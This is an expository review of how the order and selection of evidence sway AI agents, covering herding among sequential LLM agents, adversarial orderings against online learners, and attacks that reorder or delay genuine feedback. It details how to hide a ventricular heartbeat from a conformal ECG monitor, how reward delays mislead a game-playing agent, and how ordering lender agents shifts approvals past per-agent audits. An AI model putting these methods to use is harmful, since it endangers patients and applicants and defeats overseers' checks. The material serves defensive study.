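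The new version also dropped a claim in the original title. Usman had reported that feeds could push agents away from their default choices more easily than toward them, but the first version had not measured what the models chose without a feed. When the new version added that baseline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Different evidence can justify a different answer, so a response to selected evidence, unlike an order effect, isn't a failure in itself. The danger is that an agent will treat a one-sided selection as representative. Usman warned seven models that an untrusted system might have overrepresented one view, but the warning reduced the average effect by only 0.025 steps.

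A search agent may never open a document that ranks low in its results, so the order of the results can determine which documents it reads. This problem remains even if the order in which the agent reads documents doesn't affect its choices. The designer has to control what the agent retrieves, for example by requiring sources from more than one search.

Usman also developed a short test for finding vulnerable agents. A tester shows the agent five documents that favour one side, then five matching documents that favour the other, and compares its decisions. Across 18 combinations of model and decision, this difference predicted the effect of 45 other documents well, with a rank correlation of 0.855. The test identified 9 of the 13 combinations that were vulnerable to the 45 documents, with no false positives. Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, based on GPT-5.6 models, were harder to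 influence, and the 45 documents had no statistically significant effect on any single decision they made.

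## Agents that decide one after another

An agent's evidence can include what other agents have decided. When agents decide in turn and each sees the earlier choices, the first choices influence all the later agents. The order in which they decide can then change the group's decision, even if every agent updates its beliefs correctly and would not be swayed by the order of its own evidence.

### How a cascade starts

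Suppose five agents must each decide whether a product is good or bad, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent privately receives one signal, such as a test result, that is right two times in three. It sees the earlier agents' choices but not their signals. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

A good signal doubles the odds that the product is good, and a bad signal halves them. If the signals come in the order good, good, bad, bad, bad, the agents reason as follows:

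- The first agent has odds of 2 to 1 and chooses good.
- The second infers the first agent's signal from its choice, adds its own, reaches 4 to 1 and chooses good.
- The third infers two good signals. Its own bad signal lowers the odds only to 2 to 1, so it also chooses good.
- The fourth learns nothing from the third agent's choice, because the third would have chosen good with either signal. It therefore faces the same odds as the third and chooses good, and so does the fifth.

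If the three bad signals come first, the same reasoning makes all five agents choose bad. Someone who saw all five signals would have odds of 1 to 2 and would choose bad in either order.

Economists call this an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines it as a situation in which an agent does best to follow earlier choices whatever its own signal is. A cascade begins here as soon as one side is two signals ahead. Two right signals are four times as likely as two wrong ones, so even an endless line of agents settles on the wrong choice 20% of the time. The majority of 101 separate signals would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

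*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with 100 diners and two restaurants, A and B. Restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one, but 99 of the diners have private signals in favour of B. If the one diner with a signal for A arrives first, they go to A. The second diner's signal for B cancels out the first diner's choice, so they follow the initial odds and also choose A. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all 100 eat at A.

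A cascade is easy to break because it depends on a few early signals, however many agents have joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that new public information can break it even if that information is weaker than one agent's private signal. Showing agents the earlier signals instead of the earlier choices also helps. If the five agents in the example saw those signals, the first three would still choose good, but the last two would choose bad.

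People are less prone to cascades than this theory predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes Weizsäcker's analysis of many laboratory experiments, which found that people follow their own information more often than they should. This makes their choices somewhat less accurate, but it gives the people who choose after them more to learn from.

### Who should go first

When some agents are more reliable than others, the best order is not obvious. Suppose three agents decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and their private signals are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Each knows how reliable the others are and votes for the answer it thinks more likely.

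| How they vote | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 70% agent, then 60%, then 90% | 70% |
| 60% agent, then 70%, then 90% | 83% |
| 90% agent first or second | 90% |
| Separately, without seeing other votes | 83% |

In the worst order, the 60% agent always copies the 70% agent, whose signal is better than its own, so the outcome is decided before the best agent votes.

Putting the best agent first isn't always best for the group, however. If the three agents are right 65%, 66% and 67% of the time and the best one goes first, the other two copy it and the group is right 67% of the time. Voting separately would raise this to 73%. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2020) proves that when three voters receive signals that vary in strength, the voter of middle ability should go first, then the most able, then the least able. Voting in this order is more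 reliable than voting separately if the voters' abilities differ enough, but less reliable if they are similar.

In the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, junior judges spoke first in capital cases. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) shows that this rule can also fail when experts care about their reputations. If several junior experts agree, a senior one with contrary evidence may go along with them to avoid looking mistaken. Adding more capable experts can even make the group's decision worse, because the others become more reluctant to disagree.

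### Four agents and a loan application

Language models can follow one another in a similar way. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper from May 2026, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents all ran on the same model and played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent's decision was final. The researchers changed only the speaking order between runs.

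| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 97.8% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

The paper also gives 95.4% as the small Llama model's highest approval rate, but the range is about 60 points with either figure. Bajaj and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the models' answers were partly random, but with 5,760 applications, chance would normally move an approval rate by only a point or two.

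Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision, so the first speaker's influence may not explain the whole effect. In the large models, however, the agents in a chain agreed more than 99.9% of the time. The later agents must have been following the earlier ones, because the order would hardly have mattered if they had all reached the same conclusions independently.

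Unlike in the economists' cascade, all four agents had the same application, so an early decision gave the others a role's point of view rather than private information. The researchers labeled each application's risk with a fixed formula, but they report only the approval rate for each order. The results therefore show that order changed the outcome, but not which order led to the most accurate decisions.

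### Does structure matter more than scale?

The paper's full title adds that safety and fairness do not depend on model scale or alignment. Its experiment can't support the claim about alignment, because the researchers didn't compare more and less aligned models. They did compare models of different sizes, and size made a large difference. The range of approval rates fell from about 60 points with the small Llama model to 22 with the large one.

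Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make cascades worse, because agreement rose from about 90% in the small model to over 99.9% in the large ones. The larger models' agents did follow one another more closely, but their final approval rate depended less on which agents went first.

A much larger experiment also suggests that more capable models are less vulnerable. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, recommend unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group knew nothing about earlier recommendations, which showed how appealing each song was on its own. In 16 other groups of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far.

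When agents could see the counts, groups running the same model produced different hits. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. The higher a model scored on a general capability index, the less its groups' recommendations departed from independent judgment (a rank correlation of -0.85). The recommendations of GPT-5 groups departed about as much as people's had in a similar experiment with downloaded music, and those of groups running the small model Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as much.

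In the human experiment, songs that people liked independently became more popular over time in 15 of 16 groups, which partly corrected the early choices. The models showed no consistent correction. The two experiments are not closely matched because the people listened to their songs, while the models only read lyrics.

Showing agents a count of their peers' opinions may also encourage copying. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that a herd effect from other researchers' earlier work shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when a model had to infer its peers' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a count.

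### Speaking order in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether speaking first helps. Each team had one strong agent and two weak agents that ran on the same model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote of their final answers decided the team's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong agent speaking either first in every round or last in every round.

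The study measured influence using questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone and the team then adopted one of their answers.

| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Team adopts the strong agent's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team's overall accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first gave the strong agent 21 points more influence but raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. One reason is that these disagreements arose on only about 45% of the questions. Another is that the strong agent was right only 62.3% of the time when working alone, so more influence didn't always help.

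Telling the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered some of what it lost by speaking last. Its influence rose by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong one even more influence but lowered accuracy by about a point, probably because the weak agents stopped defending some correct answers. Xu and colleagues didn't test having the strong agent speak in the middle, which Alpern and Chen's result suggests is the best position.

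Speaking last can matter more if the last agent writes the final answer. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) tested three models in sequence on an exam benchmark, using all six possible orders. Accuracy was 48% and 56% in the two orders that ended with the smallest model, and 74% to 78% in the other four.

An early advantage can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. All the agents leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate.

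### What the person setting the agenda can gain

A lender who wanted to approve more loans could put its agents in the order that most favours approval. With the small Llama model, the approval rate averaged about 81% over all orders. The most favourable order would have raised it to 98%, and the least favourable would have cut it to 36%. With the large Llama model, the average was 83%, and the order could have raised it to 93% or cut it to 72%. The lender would not have to change any agent's instructions, so an auditor who checked each agent separately would find nothing different. Bajaj and colleagues recommend testing such systems with the agents in many different orders.

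The lender only has to know which roles tend to approve, but someone exploiting a pure information cascade has to know the agents' signals in advance. The five signals in the first example can come in ten different orders, and only one makes all the agents choose good. In the other nine, most choose bad. The agents' reasoning also assumes that nobody arranged the order to influence them. If they knew that someone had, they should treat two good choices at the start as much weaker evidence.

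When agents differ in ability, a person who sets the order may be able to control the result while knowing only some of the agents' views. In the team of three, a person who knows only that the 70% agent favours the option they want can put that agent first and the 60% agent second. The 90% agent will then speak too late to change the result.

### Collecting judgments before sharing them

The natural remedy is to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers, much like summarizing each tool result separately. In the five-agent example, this always gives three votes for bad and two for good. Banerjee notes that people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest withholding the first doctor's opinion from a doctor who gives a second one.

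How the system combines the agents' answers matters too. Bajaj and colleagues also had their four agents assess the applications separately and gave the results to a fifth agent, which made the decision. They write that this removes the variation due to order, but they report only one such arrangement for each model and no test of whether the order of the four reports affected the fifth agent. With the small Llama model, the fifth agent approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the large model, it approved 81.7% and distinguished better between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. Counting the votes in ordinary software would avoid any bias in the fifth agent, but with four voters the system would need a rule for ties.

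A simple vote count can also give poor answers. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the two weak agents ran the same model with its randomness turned down, so their separate answers would nearly always have matched and outvoted the strong agent. Voting would have given the team an accuracy of about 41%, far below its accuracy in either speaking order.

If the designer knows how reliable the agents are and their errors are independent, weighted votes solve this problem. The best weight for an agent that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the agents that are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, the weights are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. The best agent then outvotes the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time, whatever order the agents decide in. Two copies of the same model should count for little more than one, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

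## Online learners facing a sequence chosen by an opponent

A weighted vote works well if the designer knows how reliable each agent is. If not, a program can follow the agents' advice, record their mistakes and learn which agents to trust. Researchers call a program that chooses repeatedly and learns from its losses an online learner. An online learner can't sort its evidence before it starts, because it sees each round's losses only after making that round's choice.

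In the experts problem, the learner picks one of several experts in each round, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and then sees the losses of all the experts. An investor is in this position, since the prices of every stock are public. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked, as a doctor sees only the result of the treatment they gave. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, defines the learner's regret after $T$ rounds as

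$$R_T=(c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_T)-L^*,$$

where $c_t$ is the learner's own loss in round $t$ and $L^*$ is the total loss of the single option that turns out best in hindsight. Reordering the rounds doesn't change the total for any single option, but it can change the learner's own loss.

### Follow-the-leader

The simplest learner, follow-the-leader, always picks the expert with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, whose losses in each round are written as a pair with A's first. The losses in the first round are (0.5, 0), and the learner happens to pick B. An opponent can then arrange 50 rounds of (0, 1) and 50 rounds of (1, 0) in any order.

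If the opponent alternates them, starting with (0, 1), the learner picks B, which is ahead by 0.5, and loses 1. Now A is ahead by 0.5, so the learner switches to A, which loses 1 in the next round. This continues for all 100 rounds. The learner loses 100, while B loses 50, so the regret is 50.

If all the (0, 1) rounds come first, the learner loses 1, switches to A and loses nothing for the next 49 rounds. It then loses 1 in each of the 50 rounds of (1, 0), because A's total loss stays below B's until the end. The learner's total loss is 51. In general, the learner loses 50 plus half the number of times the lead changes.

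Follow-the-leader uses only the totals so far, and the final totals don't depend on order. B is ahead after the last round in every case, so the next choice is always the same. The order matters because the learner also had to choose in earlier rounds, when the totals did depend on it.

An opponent who can set the losses as well as their order can defeat any learner that doesn't randomize. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, the opponent predicts the learner's next choice, gives it a loss of 1 and gives every other option a loss of 0. The learner loses every round, but if there are two options, always choosing the better one would have lost at most half the rounds.

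### Hedge

Hedge, also called exponential weights, avoids this by picking at random, with better odds for experts that have done well. If expert $i$ has lost $L_i$ so far, Hedge picks it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly Hedge shifts weight away from a losing expert. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) uses a standard choice, $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, for $K$ experts and $T$ rounds. Hedge's expected regret is then at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ for every sequence of losses.

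The proof follows the sum of the weights, $W=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$, which starts at $K$.

1. If Hedge's expected loss in a round is $h$, then $\ln W$ falls by at least $\eta h-\eta^2/8$ in that round, whatever happened before.
2. At the end, $W$ is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is $L^*$.
3. Combining the two shows that Hedge's expected total is at most $L^*+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$, and the chosen $\eta$ makes the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$.

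The first step holds for any losses in any round, so the bound holds for every order. In the example, the expected loss is at most $50+5.9=55.9$. The table shows the results for three orders. The last two columns count how often each learner picks A in the 100 rounds after the first.

| Order | Follow-the-leader's loss | Hedge's expected loss | Follow-the-leader picks A | Hedge picks A (expected) |
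|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 100 | 53.2 | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 1) block first | 51 | 50.8 | 99 | 94 |
| (1, 0) block first | 50 | 50.7 | 0 | 5 |

The order affects Hedge's loss much less than follow-the-leader's, but it still strongly affects Hedge's choices. If A's owner earns a fee each time the learner takes A's advice, putting the (0, 1) rounds first instead of last raises the expected number of fees from 5 to 94. The bound limits how much loss this steering can cause the learner, but doesn't prevent the steering.

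The bound also compares Hedge only with the best fixed choice. In the alternating order, someone who noticed the pattern and switched experts every round could have lost nothing, so a regret of 3.2 doesn't mean Hedge did well.

This protection comes with higher regret on easy data. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. Hedge typically has regret of that size even on easy data, where follow-the-leader's regret stops growing.

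### When the learner sees only its own losses

Order can do more damage in a bandit problem, because an early loss can stop the learner from collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Suppose a learner tries option A in the first round and option B in the second, then always picks the one with the lower observed average loss. Over ten rounds, A's loss is 0.6 every round, while B's is 1 in one round and 0 in the other nine.

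If B's bad round comes second, the learner sees an average loss of 1 for B, never tries it again, and loses 6.4 in total. If the bad round comes later, the learner stays with B and loses 1.6. An opponent who wants the learner to use A needs to move only one round. In the experts version, the learner would also have seen B's loss of 0 in the first round and stayed with B. Randomized bandit algorithms such as EXP3, a relative of Hedge, keep trying every option and so have their own regret bounds.

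*Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) studies an opponent who chooses the losses, which are then presented in random order. In the follow-the-leader example, shuffling the 100 rounds reduces the loss from 100 in the worst order to about 55.8 on average. For a bandit learner that incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its choice, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ if the opponent controls the order, but as $\sqrt T$ if the order is random. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is a regret of about 10,000 compared with 1,000.

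A designer can shuffle a stored queue of cases, but not customers who arrive live. Even when shuffling is possible, some algorithms that work on independent random losses fail on shuffled ones. Bernasconi and colleagues built an example that keeps choosing its first option until a loss repeats. Independent draws from a limited set of values soon produce a repeat, but a shuffled list of distinct values never does, so the algorithm can stay with a bad option for the whole list.

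### Opponents who react

An oblivious opponent fixes all the losses in advance, while an adaptive one can respond to the learner's choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that ordinary regret can be misleading when the opponent is adaptive.

Suppose a buying agent can either accept a supplier's price or haggle. If it accepts on the first day, the supplier makes it lose 1 on every later day, whatever it does. If it haggles on the first day, it never loses anything. An agent that accepts first loses 100 over 101 days, but its ordinary regret is zero. Ordinary regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by choosing differently while the supplier's reactions stayed the same, and under those reactions haggling every day would also have lost 100.

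Policy regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had made the same choice from the start and the supplier had reacted to that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

Here $X_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, and the loss $f_t$ can depend on all its actions so far. The agent would have had zero loss if it had always haggled, so its policy regret is 100 if it accepted on the first day, or 50 on average if it tossed a coin that day.

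No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. With $k$ actions, every learner has some action that it takes first with probability at least $1/k$. An opponent can punish that first choice in every later round, whatever the learner does, which causes a policy regret of at least $(T-1)/k$ over $T$ rounds.

The outlook is better if the opponent's reactions depend only on the learner's current action and its last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues' remedy is to repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and give the learning algorithm only the average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers nothing but the current action, so the losses show what that action costs when the learner sticks to it. If the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

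$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the opponent still remembers the previous action, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, a batch length proportional to $T^{1/3}$ balances these effects best and gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a memory of one past action and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss.

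The supplier in the example changes the losses themselves. An opponent who must use a fixed set of rounds, and can only decide which comes next, has less power. The order doesn't affect the total loss from making the same choice every round, so policy regret equals ordinary regret, and Hedge's bound holds even if the opponent watches every choice before picking the next round.

### Altering rewards instead of reordering them

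Most published attacks on bandit learners change the rewards. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes an attacker who intercepts each reward and adds a number to it before the learner sees it. According to Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, this is the most studied kind of attack, and the usual method is to lower the rewards of every option except the attacker's target. The success of these attacks says little about what someone could achieve by reordering genuine rewards. (Delaying a genuine reward is different again, since a method such as Q-learning may credit it to the wrong action.)

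The 2024 study also proposes a way to detect altered rewards. The learner keeps a running average for each option, puts a margin of error around it after every reward, and raises an alarm if an option's intervals have no point in common. Rewards from an unchanging source should rarely trigger the alarm.

This test would miss the reordering in the bandit example. With two options, rewards between 0 and 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin after one reward is about 1.56, which is wider than the range of possible rewards. The learner abandons B after a single bad result, so there is never enough evidence to raise an alarm.

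### Language models that choose from a history

A language model can act as an online learner if its prompt contains its past choices and their results. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether the order of that history matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 records, each with one of four data-sampling strategies and its score, and asked it to choose a strategy for a new task. Swapping scores between strategies changed 80.7% of its choices, after correcting for variation between repeats. Reordering the records while keeping each strategy with its score changed none of them.

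Three GPT-5.6 models were almost as stable in earlier tests, where moving records changed 1.0% to 1.7% of choices. It changed 15.4% of choices for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but the test procedures differed, so the results can't be compared directly.

The software that stores the history can reintroduce order effects. When Xu and colleagues used a memory with 16 slots that discards the oldest arrivals, loading the same records in a different order changed 57% of choices beyond the variation between repeated runs, because different records survived. A memory that stored averages for groups of similar actions reduced this to 0.3%. The average score for the quality of choices hardly changed, from 0.673 in the original order to 0.668 in the new one, so a test of performance alone could easily have missed the problem.

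These results don't show that Astra would be safe against an opponent in a live sequence. In the main test, it always picked the strategy with the best average score, which is essentially the follow-the-leader rule. That rule gives the same answer whatever the order of a finished history, but an opponent who chooses the sequence as it unfolds can still exploit it. Nobody has tested whether Astra would keep following the rule against such an opponent, explore more, or notice the pattern.

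Early results can also affect a model's later choices in a bandit task. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, each with a 25% chance of gold. The models almost always tried planet X first. At temperature 0, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. Staying with one planet didn't reduce their expected reward, because the planets were equally good. When one planet had a 75% chance of gold, they picked it in 95% to 98% of trials. The researchers didn't reorder the rewards, so the experiment shows that the effect of early luck can persist, but not how much an opponent could gain by arranging the early results.

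In repeated games, an opponent might also exploit what a model retains of earlier moves. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to recover from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The paper suggests that an opponent could cooperate at the start and end of a game but cheat in the middle, though it doesn't test this.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on hostile sequences in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, showing it the losses of both options after each round. One sequence was the alternating example above with every loss multiplied by ten. GPT-4 identified the pattern and had low regret. When the researchers added noise to the alternation, or always put the loss on the option GPT-4 was more likely to choose, they found no reliable sign that its regret per round was shrinking. GPT-4 is now old, and there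 seems to be no similar test of the 2026 models.

One defence is to give the model a total for each option instead of the full history, so that the order of past rounds would not affect its choices. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B generally did better in ordinary bandit tasks when it received each option's average reward and number of trials instead of the raw history. But in another of Park and colleagues' sequences, where the losses alternated for a while and then always fell on the same option, GPT-4 did much worse with totals than with the full history, because the totals removed the pattern it needed to predict the next loss.

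## Delayed feedback in a heart monitor and a game-playing agent

The online learners discussed so far found out the result of each choice before making the next one. Many real systems have to wait for that feedback. A doctor may confirm a diagnosis only after a monitor has moved on to later heartbeats, and a robot may need time to work out from its sensors whether its last move was good. The system keeps making decisions in the meantime, so the timing of each piece of feedback determines which decisions it can affect. Two studies attacked such systems without falsifying any feedback. One made a heart monitor miss dangerous heartbeats, and the other stopped a game-playing agent from learning.

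### An adjustable threshold for each diagnosis

In *ConformalShift*, an August study, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) attacked a heart monitor running on recordings of real patients. One of the two also wrote the study of delayed tool results. The monitor's classifier reads each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG) and gives a probability to each of five classes, including normal and ventricular. Ventricular beats start in the lower chambers of the heart, and missing them can delay a medical review. The classifier doesn't change after training.

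The monitor uses conformal prediction to report a set of plausible classes, because reporting only the most likely class would miss many ventricular beats. It gives each class a score of one minus its probability, and the set includes the class if this score is no higher than the class's threshold. The thresholds start at 0.92, so at first the set includes every class with a probability of at least 8%. On MIT-BIH, a standard collection of ECG recordings, the sets contained 1.2 to 1.5 classes on average, depending on the classifier. They included the ventricular class for 70% to 73% of the ventricular beats that the classifier's top choice missed.

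The monitor adjusts its thresholds as doctors' diagnoses arrive. When it receives the diagnosis of a ventricular beat, the ventricular threshold $q$ changes as follows:

$$q_{\text{new}}=0.92+0.995\,(q_{\text{old}}-0.92)+0.08\,(e-0.1)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the set missed the beat's true class and 0 if the set covered it. A miss raises the threshold by 0.072, and a covered case lowers it by 0.008. Nine covered cases cancel one miss, which pushes the error rate toward the intended 10%. The factor 0.995 pulls the threshold slightly back toward 0.92 at every beat. Diagnoses of other classes do not directly affect the ventricular threshold.

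### Hiding a beat behind the delay

Order matters mainly because the feedback is delayed. The adjustments add up, so if all the feedback arrived before the monitor had to judge a particular beat, the order would matter much less. In one of the study's two set-ups, feedback on a beat arrives too late to affect any of the next four. An attacker who wants the monitor to overlook a target beat can therefore move an earlier miss into the four places before it, so that feedback on the miss arrives too late to raise the threshold for the target.

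Suppose the threshold is 0.92, the target's ventricular score is 0.9064, and three earlier beats were ventricular. The monitor covered two of them and missed one. If the feedback on all three arrives in time, the threshold rises to about 0.976 and the set for the target includes the ventricular class. If the missed beat moves into the last four places, its feedback arrives too late and only the two covered beats count. The threshold then falls to about 0.904, just below the target's score, and the ventricular class drops out of the set.

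The target's score in this example comes from MIT-BIH record 214. The classifier gave the ventricular class a probability of 9.4%, and its score was 0.9064 in both orders. In the natural order the threshold was 0.9592, so the set included the class. In the attacker's order the threshold was 0.8804, so the set left it out. Swapping two beats could account for this drop of 0.0788. If a missed ventricular beat changes places with a covered one from the last four, the monitor subtracts 0.008 where it would have added 0.072. This lowers the threshold by 0.08, less a little for the pull toward 0.92.

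Reordering can also turn a miss into a covered case, because the monitor judges each earlier beat by the threshold at that moment.

The attacker could rearrange the 24 beats before the target, moving each by at most eight places. For a second classifier, the limits were 16 beats and four places, and feedback on each beat came too late to affect the next two. A program replayed the monitor on many candidate orders and kept the one that left the ventricular threshold lowest when the target arrived.

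### How often the attack worked

Vashagh and Vashagh chose targets that the classifier had missed but the monitor had recovered in the natural order, so none would have been hidden without an attack. They tuned the attack on some MIT-BIH recordings, tested it on others, and then used the same settings on INCART, a collection from St Petersburg. The two classifiers, Extra Trees and HistGradientBoosting, both combine many decision trees.

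| Recordings | Classifier | Hidden in the attacker's order | Hidden in an average random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 4.4% |
| MIT-BIH | HistGradientBoosting | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 5.0% |
| INCART | HistGradientBoosting | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 4.5% |

The samples are tiny, and the 95% intervals for the two MIT-BIH results are wide, from 30% to 90% and from 31% to 83%. The INCART results come from a single run. The percentages cover only beats that depended on the adjustable threshold, not all ventricular beats.

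The attack on Extra Trees was weaker when each beat could move at most four places instead of eight. It hid one of the six MIT-BIH targets instead of four, and four of the 15 INCART targets instead of five.

The low rates for random orders suggest that ordinary network delays would rarely hide a target by accident. Vashagh and Vashagh also take them as evidence that an attacker has to select specific orders instead of sampling at random. That is true of an attacker who gets only one try, but one who can practise on a copy of the monitor could sample until an order works. If 4.4% of orders hide a given target, 128 random orders would include at least one of them 99.7% of the time, so a clever search program may be unnecessary.

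### A guarantee about averages

Adaptive conformal methods come with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, and so for any order. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, proved a version for feedback that arrives $\tau$ steps late. Their method adjusts a single error level by steps of size $\gamma$, without the pull toward a starting value. If the level starts at the intended error rate of 10%, the actual error rate over $T$ predictions differs from 10% by at most

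$$\frac{0.9\,\tau}{\gamma T}+\frac{\tau}{T}.$$

With $\tau=5$, $\gamma=0.08$ and 10,000 predictions, this comes to about 0.6 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows roughly 1,000 misses, on any of the predictions. Like a regret bound, it limits the total damage but doesn't prevent someone from choosing where it falls. Hiding one heartbeat changes the overall error rate by 0.01 percentage points.

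El Halabi and Brandt note that the guarantee doesn't apply to any single moment. They also measured the worst error rate over any 100 or 250 consecutive predictions, which shows whether misses cluster. The attack would barely change even this measure, since one extra miss in 100 predictions raises the rate by one percentage point.

Late feedback can cause problems even without an attacker. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, a November 2026 paper, points out that a threshold can overshoot because the system makes several predictions before it sees the effect of an adjustment. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a related guarantee for monitoring still holds when feedback is late, but only if the delay is independent of the outcomes. An attacker who delays the feedback on a beat because the monitor missed it violates that condition.

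### A reward for the wrong action

The second attack is older and targets an agent during training. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, delayed the rewards of an agent that was learning to play video games by Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

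$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The second term is the agent's own estimate of the best it can do from there. In deep Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates. The update assumes that $r$ is the reward for the action the agent has just taken.

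In the first step of a two-step game, pressing left earns 1 point and pressing right earns nothing. In the second step, neither button earns anything, and the screen looks the same whichever button the agent pressed before. With prompt rewards and no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the agent learns that left is worth 1 in the first step and right is worth 0.

Now suppose every reward arrives one step late. The first step always seems to earn nothing. The second step earns 1 point if the agent pressed left on the first, but the agent can't tell from the screen whether it did. If it tries both buttons equally often, it learns that the second step is worth 0.5 on average, whatever it presses there. Its estimate for the first step is then 0 plus 0.5 for both buttons, so it has no reason to prefer left.

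An attacker who can store genuine rewards and choose when to release them can do more harm. The attacker releases a stored 1 each time the agent presses right in the first step and a stored 0 each time it presses left. The agent learns to press right, even though the game produced every reward it received.

### Pong and Breakout

Sarkar and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. The attacker could delay a reward by up to eight steps, release stored rewards in any order, and drop some of them. The simplest attack picked a stored reward at random at each step. Another delayed every reward by eight steps, and a third used its own neural network to learn which reward would do the most harm.

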